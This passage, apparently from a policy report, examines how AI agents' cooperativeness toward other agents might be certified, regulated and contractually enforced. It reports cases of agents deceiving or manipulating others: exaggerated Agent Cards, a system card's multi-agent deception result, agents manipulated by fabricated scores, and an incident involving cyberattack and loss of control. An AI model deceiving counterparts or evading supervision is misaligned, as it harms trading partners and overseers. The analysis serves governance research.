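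An insurer could charge less for a certified agent, but only if the agent's lies and broken promises lead to claims that the insurer has to pay. Insurers also face the problem of hidden quality. In Akerlof's example of medical insurance for people over 65, healthier customers drop out as the premium rises, the remaining ones cost more to insure, and there may be no premium at which an insurer can sell. Similarly, a factory knows its own instructions to the agent better than an insurer does. If all agents had the same premium, the careful factories would probably drop out first. The insurer therefore needs a good measure of cooperativeness before it can offer the discount that would persuade factories to get measured.

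### A signature on a claim

Engineers have built several kinds of credentials for agents, and some are technically impressive. They mostly establish who made a claim.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents from different software makers exchange messages and tasks. An agent using it publishes a file called an Agent Card at a standard web address, listing the skills it claims to have. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis by Trustwave SpiderLabs in which a malicious agent wins most of the tasks by exaggerating its abilities on its card, without needing to fake its identity.

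*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing such self-advertising with AgentFacts, documents about an agent that are digitally signed by outside issuers such as companies, consortia or certification authorities. AgentFacts use the W3C's "verifiable credentials", a web standard for signed claims. Any change to a signed document invalidates its signature.

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which agents from two organizations exchange such credentials over A2A. If the factory used this prototype, the steps would be as follows.

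1. An issuer tests or otherwise checks the purchasing agent and signs a claim about it.
2. The purchasing agent stores the signed claim and sends it to the supplier's agent when they first meet.
3. The supplier's agent looks up the issuer's public key on a shared ledger and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that the claim belongs to the agent that sent it.
4. The supplier's agent decides whether it trusts the issuer.

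Software can settle the third step conclusively, but not the fourth, which depends on what Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call "organizational trust", meaning confidence that the issuer acts honestly. The security proof for Xu and colleagues' system likewise assumes that issuers issue credentials correctly. That system adds a live challenge in which an agent has to show its current context and workload. The challenge tests whether the agent is in the condition it claims, not whether it will keep a promise.

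ERC-8004's register for independent checks has the same limit. The original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes two kinds of check. A validator can re-run a job from its recorded inputs, or verify a proof from secure hardware that the job ran as claimed. The register then records the validator's response as a number between 0 and 100. A re-run could show that the purchasing agent produced a given forecast, but not that the factory meant to buy that many brackets.

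| Credential | What the supplier can confirm | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | What the agent's operator has published | Every claim on the card |
| TLS certificate (the padlock in a web browser) | Who controls the web domain | Everything about the agent's behaviour |
| AgentFacts and other verifiable credentials | Who signed the claim, and that nobody has altered it | That the issuer is honest and used a good test |
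| ERC-8004 validation | Which validator gave which response | That the validator is honest and checked the right thing |
| Secure hardware | That a particular program turned a particular input into the output | That the program behaves cooperatively |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for data. In its example, a program fetches a weather report, and secure computing can prove that the report came from a certain website but not that it is raining in New York.

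These tools can stop someone from forging a claim, but they can't make the claim reliable, so a certifier needs a good test first. With one, a signed credential could carry the result to every supplier, and secure hardware could help prove that the factory was running the configuration that passed.

### What current certificates cover

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. The certificate covers the organization's management system, not how any particular agent behaved in a test.

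AIUC-1 is closer to what the supplier needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Schellman, one of its auditors, describes it as an assessment of specific agent deployments. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, it combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with an audit of the company's policies and controls.

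*AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, the website of a tool that helps companies prepare, lists some of the individual requirements.

- The agent resists adversarial inputs, and the company detects and filters them.
- The agent doesn't reveal more information than it should.
- The company restricts unsafe use of tools, and a third party tests this.
- A third party tests for harmful outputs and for outputs outside the agent's intended scope.

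Outside testers must repeat the adversarial tests every quarter. An April 2026 update put more weight on approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitoring of third parties, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*.

None of these descriptions mentions testing whether an agent is honest with another company's agent or keeps its agreements. The requirement on harmful outputs might catch some lies to a supplier, depending on how the tester defines harm, and logged actions could help to prove a broken promise afterwards. In a comment to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, AIUC lists multi-agent interactions among the risks that the board's report addresses, but this doesn't show that AIUC-1 tests for them.

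The security tests mostly protect the company that deploys the agent. They check whether an outsider can manipulate the purchasing agent, but an agent could resist every trick a supplier's agent tried and still mislead that supplier with inflated forecasts. This is roughly what one would expect when the company buying the certificate chooses which tests to pay for.

### When agents read the score

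If a certifier published cooperativeness scores, the agents would presumably read them before dealing with one another, and this could change how they behave.

In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time.

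Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to do well for themselves. If a partner will probably make the same choice as the agent, the agent may earn more by cooperating. Suppose the partner copies the agent's choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the bracket trade, cooperating earns 3*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds one third. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's. GPT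 5.4 mini tended to reason as these theorists do, and defected.

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models which benchmark the similarity score supposedly came from. It made little difference whether the benchmark covered moral dilemmas, personality or expert knowledge. In two versions the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner will behave. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

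The experiment shows that a number describing a partner can move some models from never cooperating to always cooperating. But these scores measured similarity, so it doesn't directly show what a published cooperativeness score would do. A high cooperativeness score might make partners more trusting, which would lead the agent to cooperate more and seem to confirm the score. Or it might attract exploitation, because an agent that is sure to cooperate is the most profitable one to cheat. Certifiers should therefore test agents both with and without visible scores, since results without them may not describe a market where every agent has one.

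The results with random scores also weaken the case for leaving the market to sort good labels from bad. In Spence's model, employers find out how productive their workers are and stop paying for signals that don't predict it. But if agents trust almost any high number, the developer of an uncooperative agent can invent a benchmark, publish a score of 98% and get some of the benefit without making the agent more cooperative. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents.

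### Who pays the certifier?

The market would then depend on the certifier's honesty. Akerlof makes this point about schools, which certify their students' abilities to employers. When employers consider a school unreliable, even its able students lose opportunities. A lax certifier would hurt the developers of cooperative agents, because suppliers would discount their certificates along with everyone else's.

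Companies usually pay their own certifiers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied how this arrangement affected pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

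An auditor of cooperativeness would probably have even more room to be lenient than a pollution auditor. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for broken promises, and an agent's results vary from run to run. A developer could also choose the certifier whose scenarios best suited its model.

Insurance might reduce this problem. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a page by a software vendor, describes AIUC's certificate as backed by insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures loses money if it certifies bad agents, so it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks. But the insurer pays only when someone makes a claim, and a supplier that never discovers an inflated forecast won't make one.

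## Do laws and safety frameworks set rules for conduct towards other agents?

A law could require developers to prove that their agents are cooperative if buyers won't pay them to do so. The EU's rules come closest, since they name collusion between AI systems as something the leading developers should consider, but they don't clearly require anyone to test for it. California's and New York's laws aim to prevent catastrophes, and developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with the dangerous things a single model can do. These laws and frameworks offer little help to, for example, a supplier that wants honest forecasts from a purchasing agent.

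### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many purposes, such as GPT or Claude) broad enough to cover them. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

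The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. A purchasing agent that emails a supplier's sales manager therefore has to say that it is AI. Because the rule protects people, it gives little protection to a supplier whose own agent handles the exchange.

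The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort a person's decisions and cause significant harm. A lie between agents fits this ban poorly unless it misleads a human. Even then, an inflated forecast for metal brackets would probably cause too little harm to qualify.

The rules that most directly mention other systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and not to ordinary purchasing. Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applicants, some of whom send agents of their own. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the company that provides the bank's agent must make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems, and must protect it against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. These duties mainly protect the bank's agent from the applicants' agents, and don't require it to be honest with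 them.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the agent after release and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal that an agent treats others badly. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which don't include fair dealing with another party's agent.

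These duties also have little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans.

### Does the Code of Practice require a test for collusion?

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the chapter's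 text.

An appendix to the chapter lists possible sources of "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. The list includes models' tendencies towards "colluding" with other AI systems and towards miscoordination or conflict with them. It also includes tendencies towards deception and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

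Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* interprets this list as naming tendencies that must be evaluated. The Code's wording is weaker. A developer that follows the Code has to take four steps.

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model might pose and that could be systemic.
2. It analyses these risks, including what might cause them. Collusion comes in here, as one possible cause.
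3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. Four are always included: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
4. It evaluates the model for every risk that remains.

The developer should therefore consider collusion in the second step, but it has to test for collusion only if collusion bears on a risk that remains in the fourth. Price-fixing by AI agents might qualify, since the Code mentions economic security among its examples. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In Lee's experiment, sellers running on each provider's cheapest model came close to the monopoly price, so a developer could argue that price-fixing doesn't meet this condition.

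The four fixed risks may lead to some multi-agent testing anyway. The Hugging Face incident, in which about 700 agents took part, involved two of them, cyberattack and loss of control. After that, a developer that had tested only one agent at a time would have trouble arguing that its evaluations were "state-of-the-art", as the Code requires. But such tests would check for agents that conspire to break into computers or escape supervision, and wouldn't show whether a purchasing agent keeps its promises to a supplier.

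Nugteren also describes techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents as required by the Code. However, the Code lists them, along with model identifiers and special communication protocols, as examples of safety measures from which a developer can choose.

### The Code's standard for a good test

The Code has stricter requirements for the quality of tests than for what they measure. It requires "external validity", which the European Commission (2025) defines in the glossary as calibration that lets results serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. This is close to predictive validity. A developer can show it by, for example, documenting how the test differs from the real world, which is much easier than measuring the effect of those differences.

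The Code also contains several requirements that would suit a test of cooperativeness. Developers should give the model scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, and reduce the risk that it deceives the tester. They normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

A developer that used GovSim or a prisoner's dilemma to assess a systemic risk would struggle to meet this standard, because nobody has shown that scores in these games predict how agents treat trading partners. The standard could therefore discourage developers from testing cooperation at all if they can reasonably leave it out of the risks they identify.

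### Model updates and edited prompts

The Code treats "a model" as a family of versions. When developers assess a risk, they have to consider all the versions that contribute to it, including the most advanced and the most widely used, as well as the software they can reasonably foresee others building the model into. This sensibly addresses the problem that one certificate can't describe every version.

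The Code exempts developers from using outside evaluators for an updated model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of relevant capabilities and have no known difference in its tendencies that would materially increase the risk. A developer that never measures how its models treat other agents won't know of any such difference. The Code asks developers to leave a safety margin for what they don't know, but a fall in cooperation as large as Affonso found between some versions could still go unnoticed.

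These rules mostly don't cover the operator's changes. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A factory that rewrites its agent's instructions does no training, and fine-tuning the agent on past negotiations would use a tiny fraction of that computing power.

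High-risk systems instead need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices. Certificates from outside bodies can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. That is a long time for an agent whose provider may replace the model every few weeks.

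### What the EU has enforced so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

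The Office has limited staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Safety unit grow to 100.

Responsibility for supervising the purchasing agent would also be split. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, and also supervises the agent if the same company built both. If a different company built the agent, a national authority supervises it. An investigation of how two such agents cheated each other could therefore involve the AI Office and authorities in two countries.

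### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report how they assessed those risks before releasing a new model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers some conduct towards other parties. It includes a single incident in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft, including theft by false pretences, if a person did it. But the incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Suppose 100,000 purchasing agents running on the same model each cheat a supplier out of $20,000. The total loss is $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 100,000 separate incidents.

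New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form closely follows the Californian law, so it is also unlikely to cover a dishonest purchasing agent. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents (72 hours instead of 15 days).

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits. The defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage, so it had little relevance to a supplier that loses money on a broken promise. A defence like this would also make a bad test more harmful, because an injured person might lose a claim due to a meaningless certificate.

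### Developers' frameworks and official guidance

The leading developers also set out, in voluntary frameworks, what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 covers similar dangers as well as harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. A model doesn't cross any of these thresholds by being skilled at cheating trading partners.

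Developers sometimes test such conduct and publish the results without a legal duty to do so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a multi-agent test in which the model was instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. The model manipulated or deceived other participants more readily than earlier models did. But no threshold was attached to the result, so it had no automatic consequence for the model's release.

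Government institutes have focused on other problems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models but has no regulation to enforce. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, started an initiative on standards for agents that emphasises security, identity and interoperability. Such standards would help the supplier's agent identify who it is dealing with, much as signed credentials do.

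Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, is more direct, advising organisations to test their agents together as well as individually because new problems can appear when agents interact. This advice works best when one organisation runs all the agents involved. The factory can't easily test its purchasing agent with the agents of suppliers it has not met.

| Rules | Status at the end of 2026 | What developers or operators assess | Who does it | Conduct towards other agents |
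|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with duties now in force | Four fixed risks and any others the developer identifies | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | A possible source of risk to consider |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and security, among other things | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Monitored "where relevant" |
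| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks | Developer, which discloses the role of outsiders | Only as part of a catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Catastrophic risks | Developer | Only as part of a catastrophe |
| Developers' frameworks | Voluntary | Severe dangers from a model | Developer, with some outside testing | No threshold of its own |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Agents before deployment | Organisation that deploys them | Joint tests recommended |

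### Why the rules focus on single models

Training a leading model takes enormous resources, so only a few companies do it, and regulators can find them. This has led to what Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call "model-level governance", in which a developer measures what a model can do and adds safeguards before release.

They argue that this approach misses "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from the base model, such as better scaffolds or more computing power at the time of use. Many agents interacting can also create collective capabilities that nobody could predict from one model. A small flaw may matter more if most agents share it, and agents that react to one another can spread a local failure from one to the next.

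Goemans and colleagues name three kinds of failure between agents (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), which they take from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Hammond and colleagues. Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but fail to work together, and conflict happens when their differing goals prevent cooperation that would have helped them all. Goemans and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can't assess these failures by testing a model in isolation.

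An auditor can learn something about whether an agent keeps promises by testing it with scripted partners, but can't work out the result for a whole market this way. In Lee's experiment, average prices were much higher in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers than in markets with one seller from each provider. If a law set a price limit between the two averages, it would be unclear which developer had broken it, because the same models would be above the limit in one market and below it in the other.

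Responsibility is also hard to assign when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. Suppose the factory's agent inflates its forecasts because the supplier's agent delivers less than it promises, and the supplier's agent under-delivers because it expects inflated forecasts. Each company can show that its agent reacted sensibly to the other's, and neither could fix the problem alone without losing money at first.

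The difficulty shows in the Code's rules for reporting serious incidents, which require a developer to describe the chain of events and how its own model contributed. If the two agents run on different developers' models, each developer may see only the messages that reached its own model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which sorts agents into nine kinds of deployment and identifies the rules that apply to each, lists transparency across such chains as one of the problems specific to agents. Small losses from a broken promise wouldn't count as a serious incident.

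Even if legislators wanted to close the gap, they would have no accepted test to write into law. Reid and colleagues include multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods that other controls depend on. If a law only required agents to be "cooperative", the regulator would have to choose between tests that can rank the same agents differently and decide whose losses count.

### Should the law require multi-agent tests now?

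Goemans and colleagues want researchers to develop better multi-agent evaluations, and they think it prudent to prepare rules beyond the model level before the current rules have been shown to fail. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) says that it is crucial to certify agents' safety before deployment, and that developers should rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on tests that reflect real use. Both papers provide arguments for a legal duty to test how agents treat one another, though neither sets out such a duty.

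The strongest of these arguments is that a duty on all the leading developers would share the cost of better tests among them. Without it, a developer that paid for a validation study in a real market would bear the whole cost, and its rivals could use the results. The duty would also create steady work for outside evaluators.

Compulsory tests also produce the records needed to validate them. Baughan and Sexton could compare drivers' test faults with their later accidents because every driver has to take the test. If only developers with good results test their agents, researchers will never get a comparable sample.

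The case for waiting is that a weak test could do harm once a law requires it. Developers will train their models to pass, and the score will then be a poorer guide to behaviour elsewhere. Suppliers might still trust agents more than they did when there was no test. The test would also be hard to replace, because companies that had paid to pass it would resist a new one.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that adding new kinds of governance too early would spread resources thin and create an inefficient patchwork. A rough calculation suggests that checking multi-agent results would be a noticeable but bearable burden on the AI Office. If ten developers each release three models a year, and two people each spend 20 working days on each model, the work takes 1,200 person-days a year. That is between five and six full-time staff, or about 15% of a unit of 36.

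Supporters of a duty can reply that the wait for a validated test could last indefinitely, because the developers who could validate one have little reason to do so. Those who prefer to wait can answer that governments and charities could fund the research instead. This is a fair point for open-weight models, which anyone can run, but it is weaker for hosted models, because outside researchers depend on the developer for early access, internal details and records of real use.

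The two sides disagree less if the law requires the leading developers to run several multi-agent tests and report the results, but sets no minimum score. Developers would then have less reason to train for the tests. They might still do so to impress customers, but the regulator could keep the detailed results confidential. The Code already works roughly like this, since developers send full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries.

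Leaving out the pass mark would also improve the evidence. If agents with poor scores stay on the market, researchers can check whether they break more promises. The driving-test study had no equivalent data on learners who failed. This approach would be unacceptable for dangerous capabilities, but the harm from one more unreliable purchasing agent is small enough for contracts or a compensation fund to cover.

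A duty of this kind seems better than either waiting or setting a pass mark now, as long as the regulator can replace tests that turn out to predict nothing. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, and the tests could be reviewed on the same schedule. The duty would not directly protect the supplier until at least one of the tests proves useful.

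## Can anyone be held to cooperative conduct without an agreed measure?

Until a useful test exists, a supplier can hold a factory responsible for what its purchasing agent does. A court, an arbitrator or a marketplace can judge particular acts afterwards, whereas a certifier has to assess the agent's disposition in advance. Judging acts requires a rule and a record of what happened, but no score for cooperativeness.

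The prospect of such a judgement can also change how an agent acts. In the monthly bracket trade, an agent that misleads an honest partner earns 5 instead of 3, and the partner earns 0 instead of 3. If the cheat has to repay the partner's loss of 3, it keeps only 2, less than it would have earned honestly. But the partner has to notice the breach, prove it and collect the money. If the chance of all three is *q*, the cheat gains 2 and expects to repay 3*q*, so cheating is unprofitable only when *q* is above two thirds. That might be true for a cancelled order, but not for an inflated forecast that nobody notices.

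### Selfish models with enforceable contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such arrangements work on language models. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in every combination of models. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

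| Arrangement | How it works | Average result | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | New partner each round, whose recent moves are visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| Fuller reputation | The same, plus the moves of the partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
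| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

Under mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players then voted on which proposal to use. With the payoffs of the bracket trade, a good contract would make any agent that misleads the other pay it 3. An honest agent then earns 3 whatever its partner does, while a misleading one earns 2 or 1. A good mediator would announce that it will deal honestly for both agents if both hand it the decision, and that if only one does, it will mislead the other on that agent's behalf. If its partner hands over the decision, an agent then earns 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by staying out.

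A supplier with such a contract doesn't need to know whether the purchasing agent is selfish, as long as the agent understands its own interests. That understanding is a matter of capability, which GovSim and the Concordia contest mainly test. This fits the finding that mediation and contracts worked best between capable models. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned between 76% and 87%, compared with 58% for the small Qwen3-30B and 24% for the old GPT-4o. The last two often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them.

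A contract can make agents cooperate and still leave one of them with a poor deal, which the average for contracts hides. Gemini without reasoning earned 114%, more than if everyone had simply cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude earned 56%, though with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

The software in these games recorded every move correctly and made every payment, so *q* was effectively 1. Two suppliers could also sign a contract to keep their prices high, a kind of collusion that Tewolde and colleagues warn about.

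### A broken delivery agreement

Outside a simulation, someone has to write the rule and keep the record. Suppose the factory's agent orders 20,000 brackets at £1 each on 1 March, for delivery by 31 March, and the supplier's agent accepts. On 8 March, another customer offers £1.20 each. The supplier's agent cancels the factory's order and sells the brackets to the other customer, which earns the supplier an extra £4,000. The factory has to buy its brackets elsewhere at £1.30 each, which costs it an extra £6,000.

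If the contract only required both agents to "act cooperatively", the supplier could argue that its agent did so by giving three weeks' notice and offering to deliver in May instead. The factory would disagree, and an arbitrator would have no agreed measure to settle the dispute. If the contract barred either side from withdrawing after acceptance, the arbitrator would only have to check whether the supplier's agent accepted and then withdrew. The supplier would owe £6,000 and would have lost £2,000 by cancelling.

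The arbitrator would need four records, and Reid and colleagues recommend versions of the first three.

- An acknowledgement of the terms, which both agents send before the deal closes. Without it, one agent might take "delivery" to mean leaving the supplier's warehouse while the other takes it to mean reaching the factory. Brackets that left on 31 March and arrived on 2 April would then be on time for one company and late for the other.
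- Each agent's permissions at the moment of acceptance, in case a company claims that its agent had no authority to make the deal.
- The messages themselves, signed by the company that sent them and stored in a log that neither company can alter. A signature shows only who vouched for a record, so the arbitrator should compare the records from both sides.
- The invoice for the replacement brackets, which shows the factory's loss.

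None of these records shows why the supplier's agent withdrew. It may have been greedy, misread an instruction or changed its behaviour after a model update. The reason matters if the supplier wants its money back from the company that sold it the agent, but doesn't affect the factory's claim.

Reid and colleagues also recommend cancellation periods for high-value deals. In their example, a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal that the company no longer allows. A cancellation period would let the company cancel the deal.

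A cancellation period also weakens the promise not to withdraw. If the bracket contract had allowed either side to cancel within ten days, the supplier's agent would have broken no rule on 8 March. An agent could even accept offers from ten suppliers and then cancel nine. The period should be just long enough for a person to check the deal, perhaps 24 hours, and the promise should bind both sides after that.

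### Which promises can a contract enforce?

A promise is easiest to enforce when an outsider can tell from the record whether someone broke it, without judging motives. Courts sometimes enforce broad duties such as good faith, but they can draw on long experience of how merchants behave, and there is no comparable custom for AI agents yet. Companies can often replace a vague promise with an exact one, though this usually loses some of the original meaning.

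| Vague promise | Exact promise | Conduct it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| To be cooperative | Not to withdraw more than 24 hours after acceptance | Delivering as late as the terms permit |
| To give honest forecasts | To buy at least 80% of the forecast or pay for the unused capacity | Inflating every forecast by up to a quarter |
| To deal fairly | To query any price below half of the previous one | Exploiting a mistake in the quantity or the date |

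The second promise is the most useful to the supplier, because it no longer has to prove that the factory's agent lied. The factory pays for the idle capacity whether the forecast was dishonest or just wrong. Since the factory now bears the cost of its honest mistakes, it will probably ask for a lower price.

The third promise covers the misplaced decimal point only because someone anticipated it. Agents will meet situations that no contract mentions, and in those the supplier still depends on the purchasing agent's disposition. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may interpret a task in ways a human employee never would, so the list of things to forbid is probably longer for agents than for people.

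A marketplace can put the same promises in its terms for everyone who trades there, so each pair of companies doesn't have to negotiate them. It can also specify who arbitrates disputes and what evidence counts. But the terms bind only those who have accepted them, and an agent on the open internet may deal with strangers who haven't.

### When a developer claims that its agent is cooperative

If a developer advertises its agent as cooperative, the law on misleading claims may apply. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate, and the FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text effectively.

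According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

This approach doesn't require an agreed measure of cooperativeness, because the company that makes the claim has to support it. A developer that advertised an agent as "98% cooperative" based on a fishing game would be much like Workado, making a general claim with evidence from one narrow setting.

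However, the developer can avoid the problem by being vague. Under the FTC's *Legal Framework for Commission Action*, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Boasts that no reasonable person takes seriously usually fall outside false-advertising law. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's handbook, gives "the best pizza in the world" as a likely example. "Our agent is a great partner" is probably also safe, but "our agent keeps 98% of its promises" is a claim someone could check. The law may therefore discourage the claims that would be most informative to a supplier.

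The FTC has also narrowed its work on AI. In December 2025, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency now takes less action over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A developer that never mentions cooperativeness would face little risk under this policy, even if its agents lie to suppliers.

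Penalties vary a lot. The FTC (2026) announced in August that Cox Media Group and two other firms have to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. Air AI, which misled small businesses about what they would earn, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators have to pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to The National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). In these cases, the deceived companies had bought the product. The supplier hasn't bought the purchasing agent, so it would have a harder time complaining about the agent's advertising.

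### Who answers for the agent's acts?

The supplier might instead make a claim against whoever is responsible for the agent. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered a related question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes a web browser with an AI shopping agent. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store, and argued that Perplexity was breaking a federal law against unauthorized access to computers.

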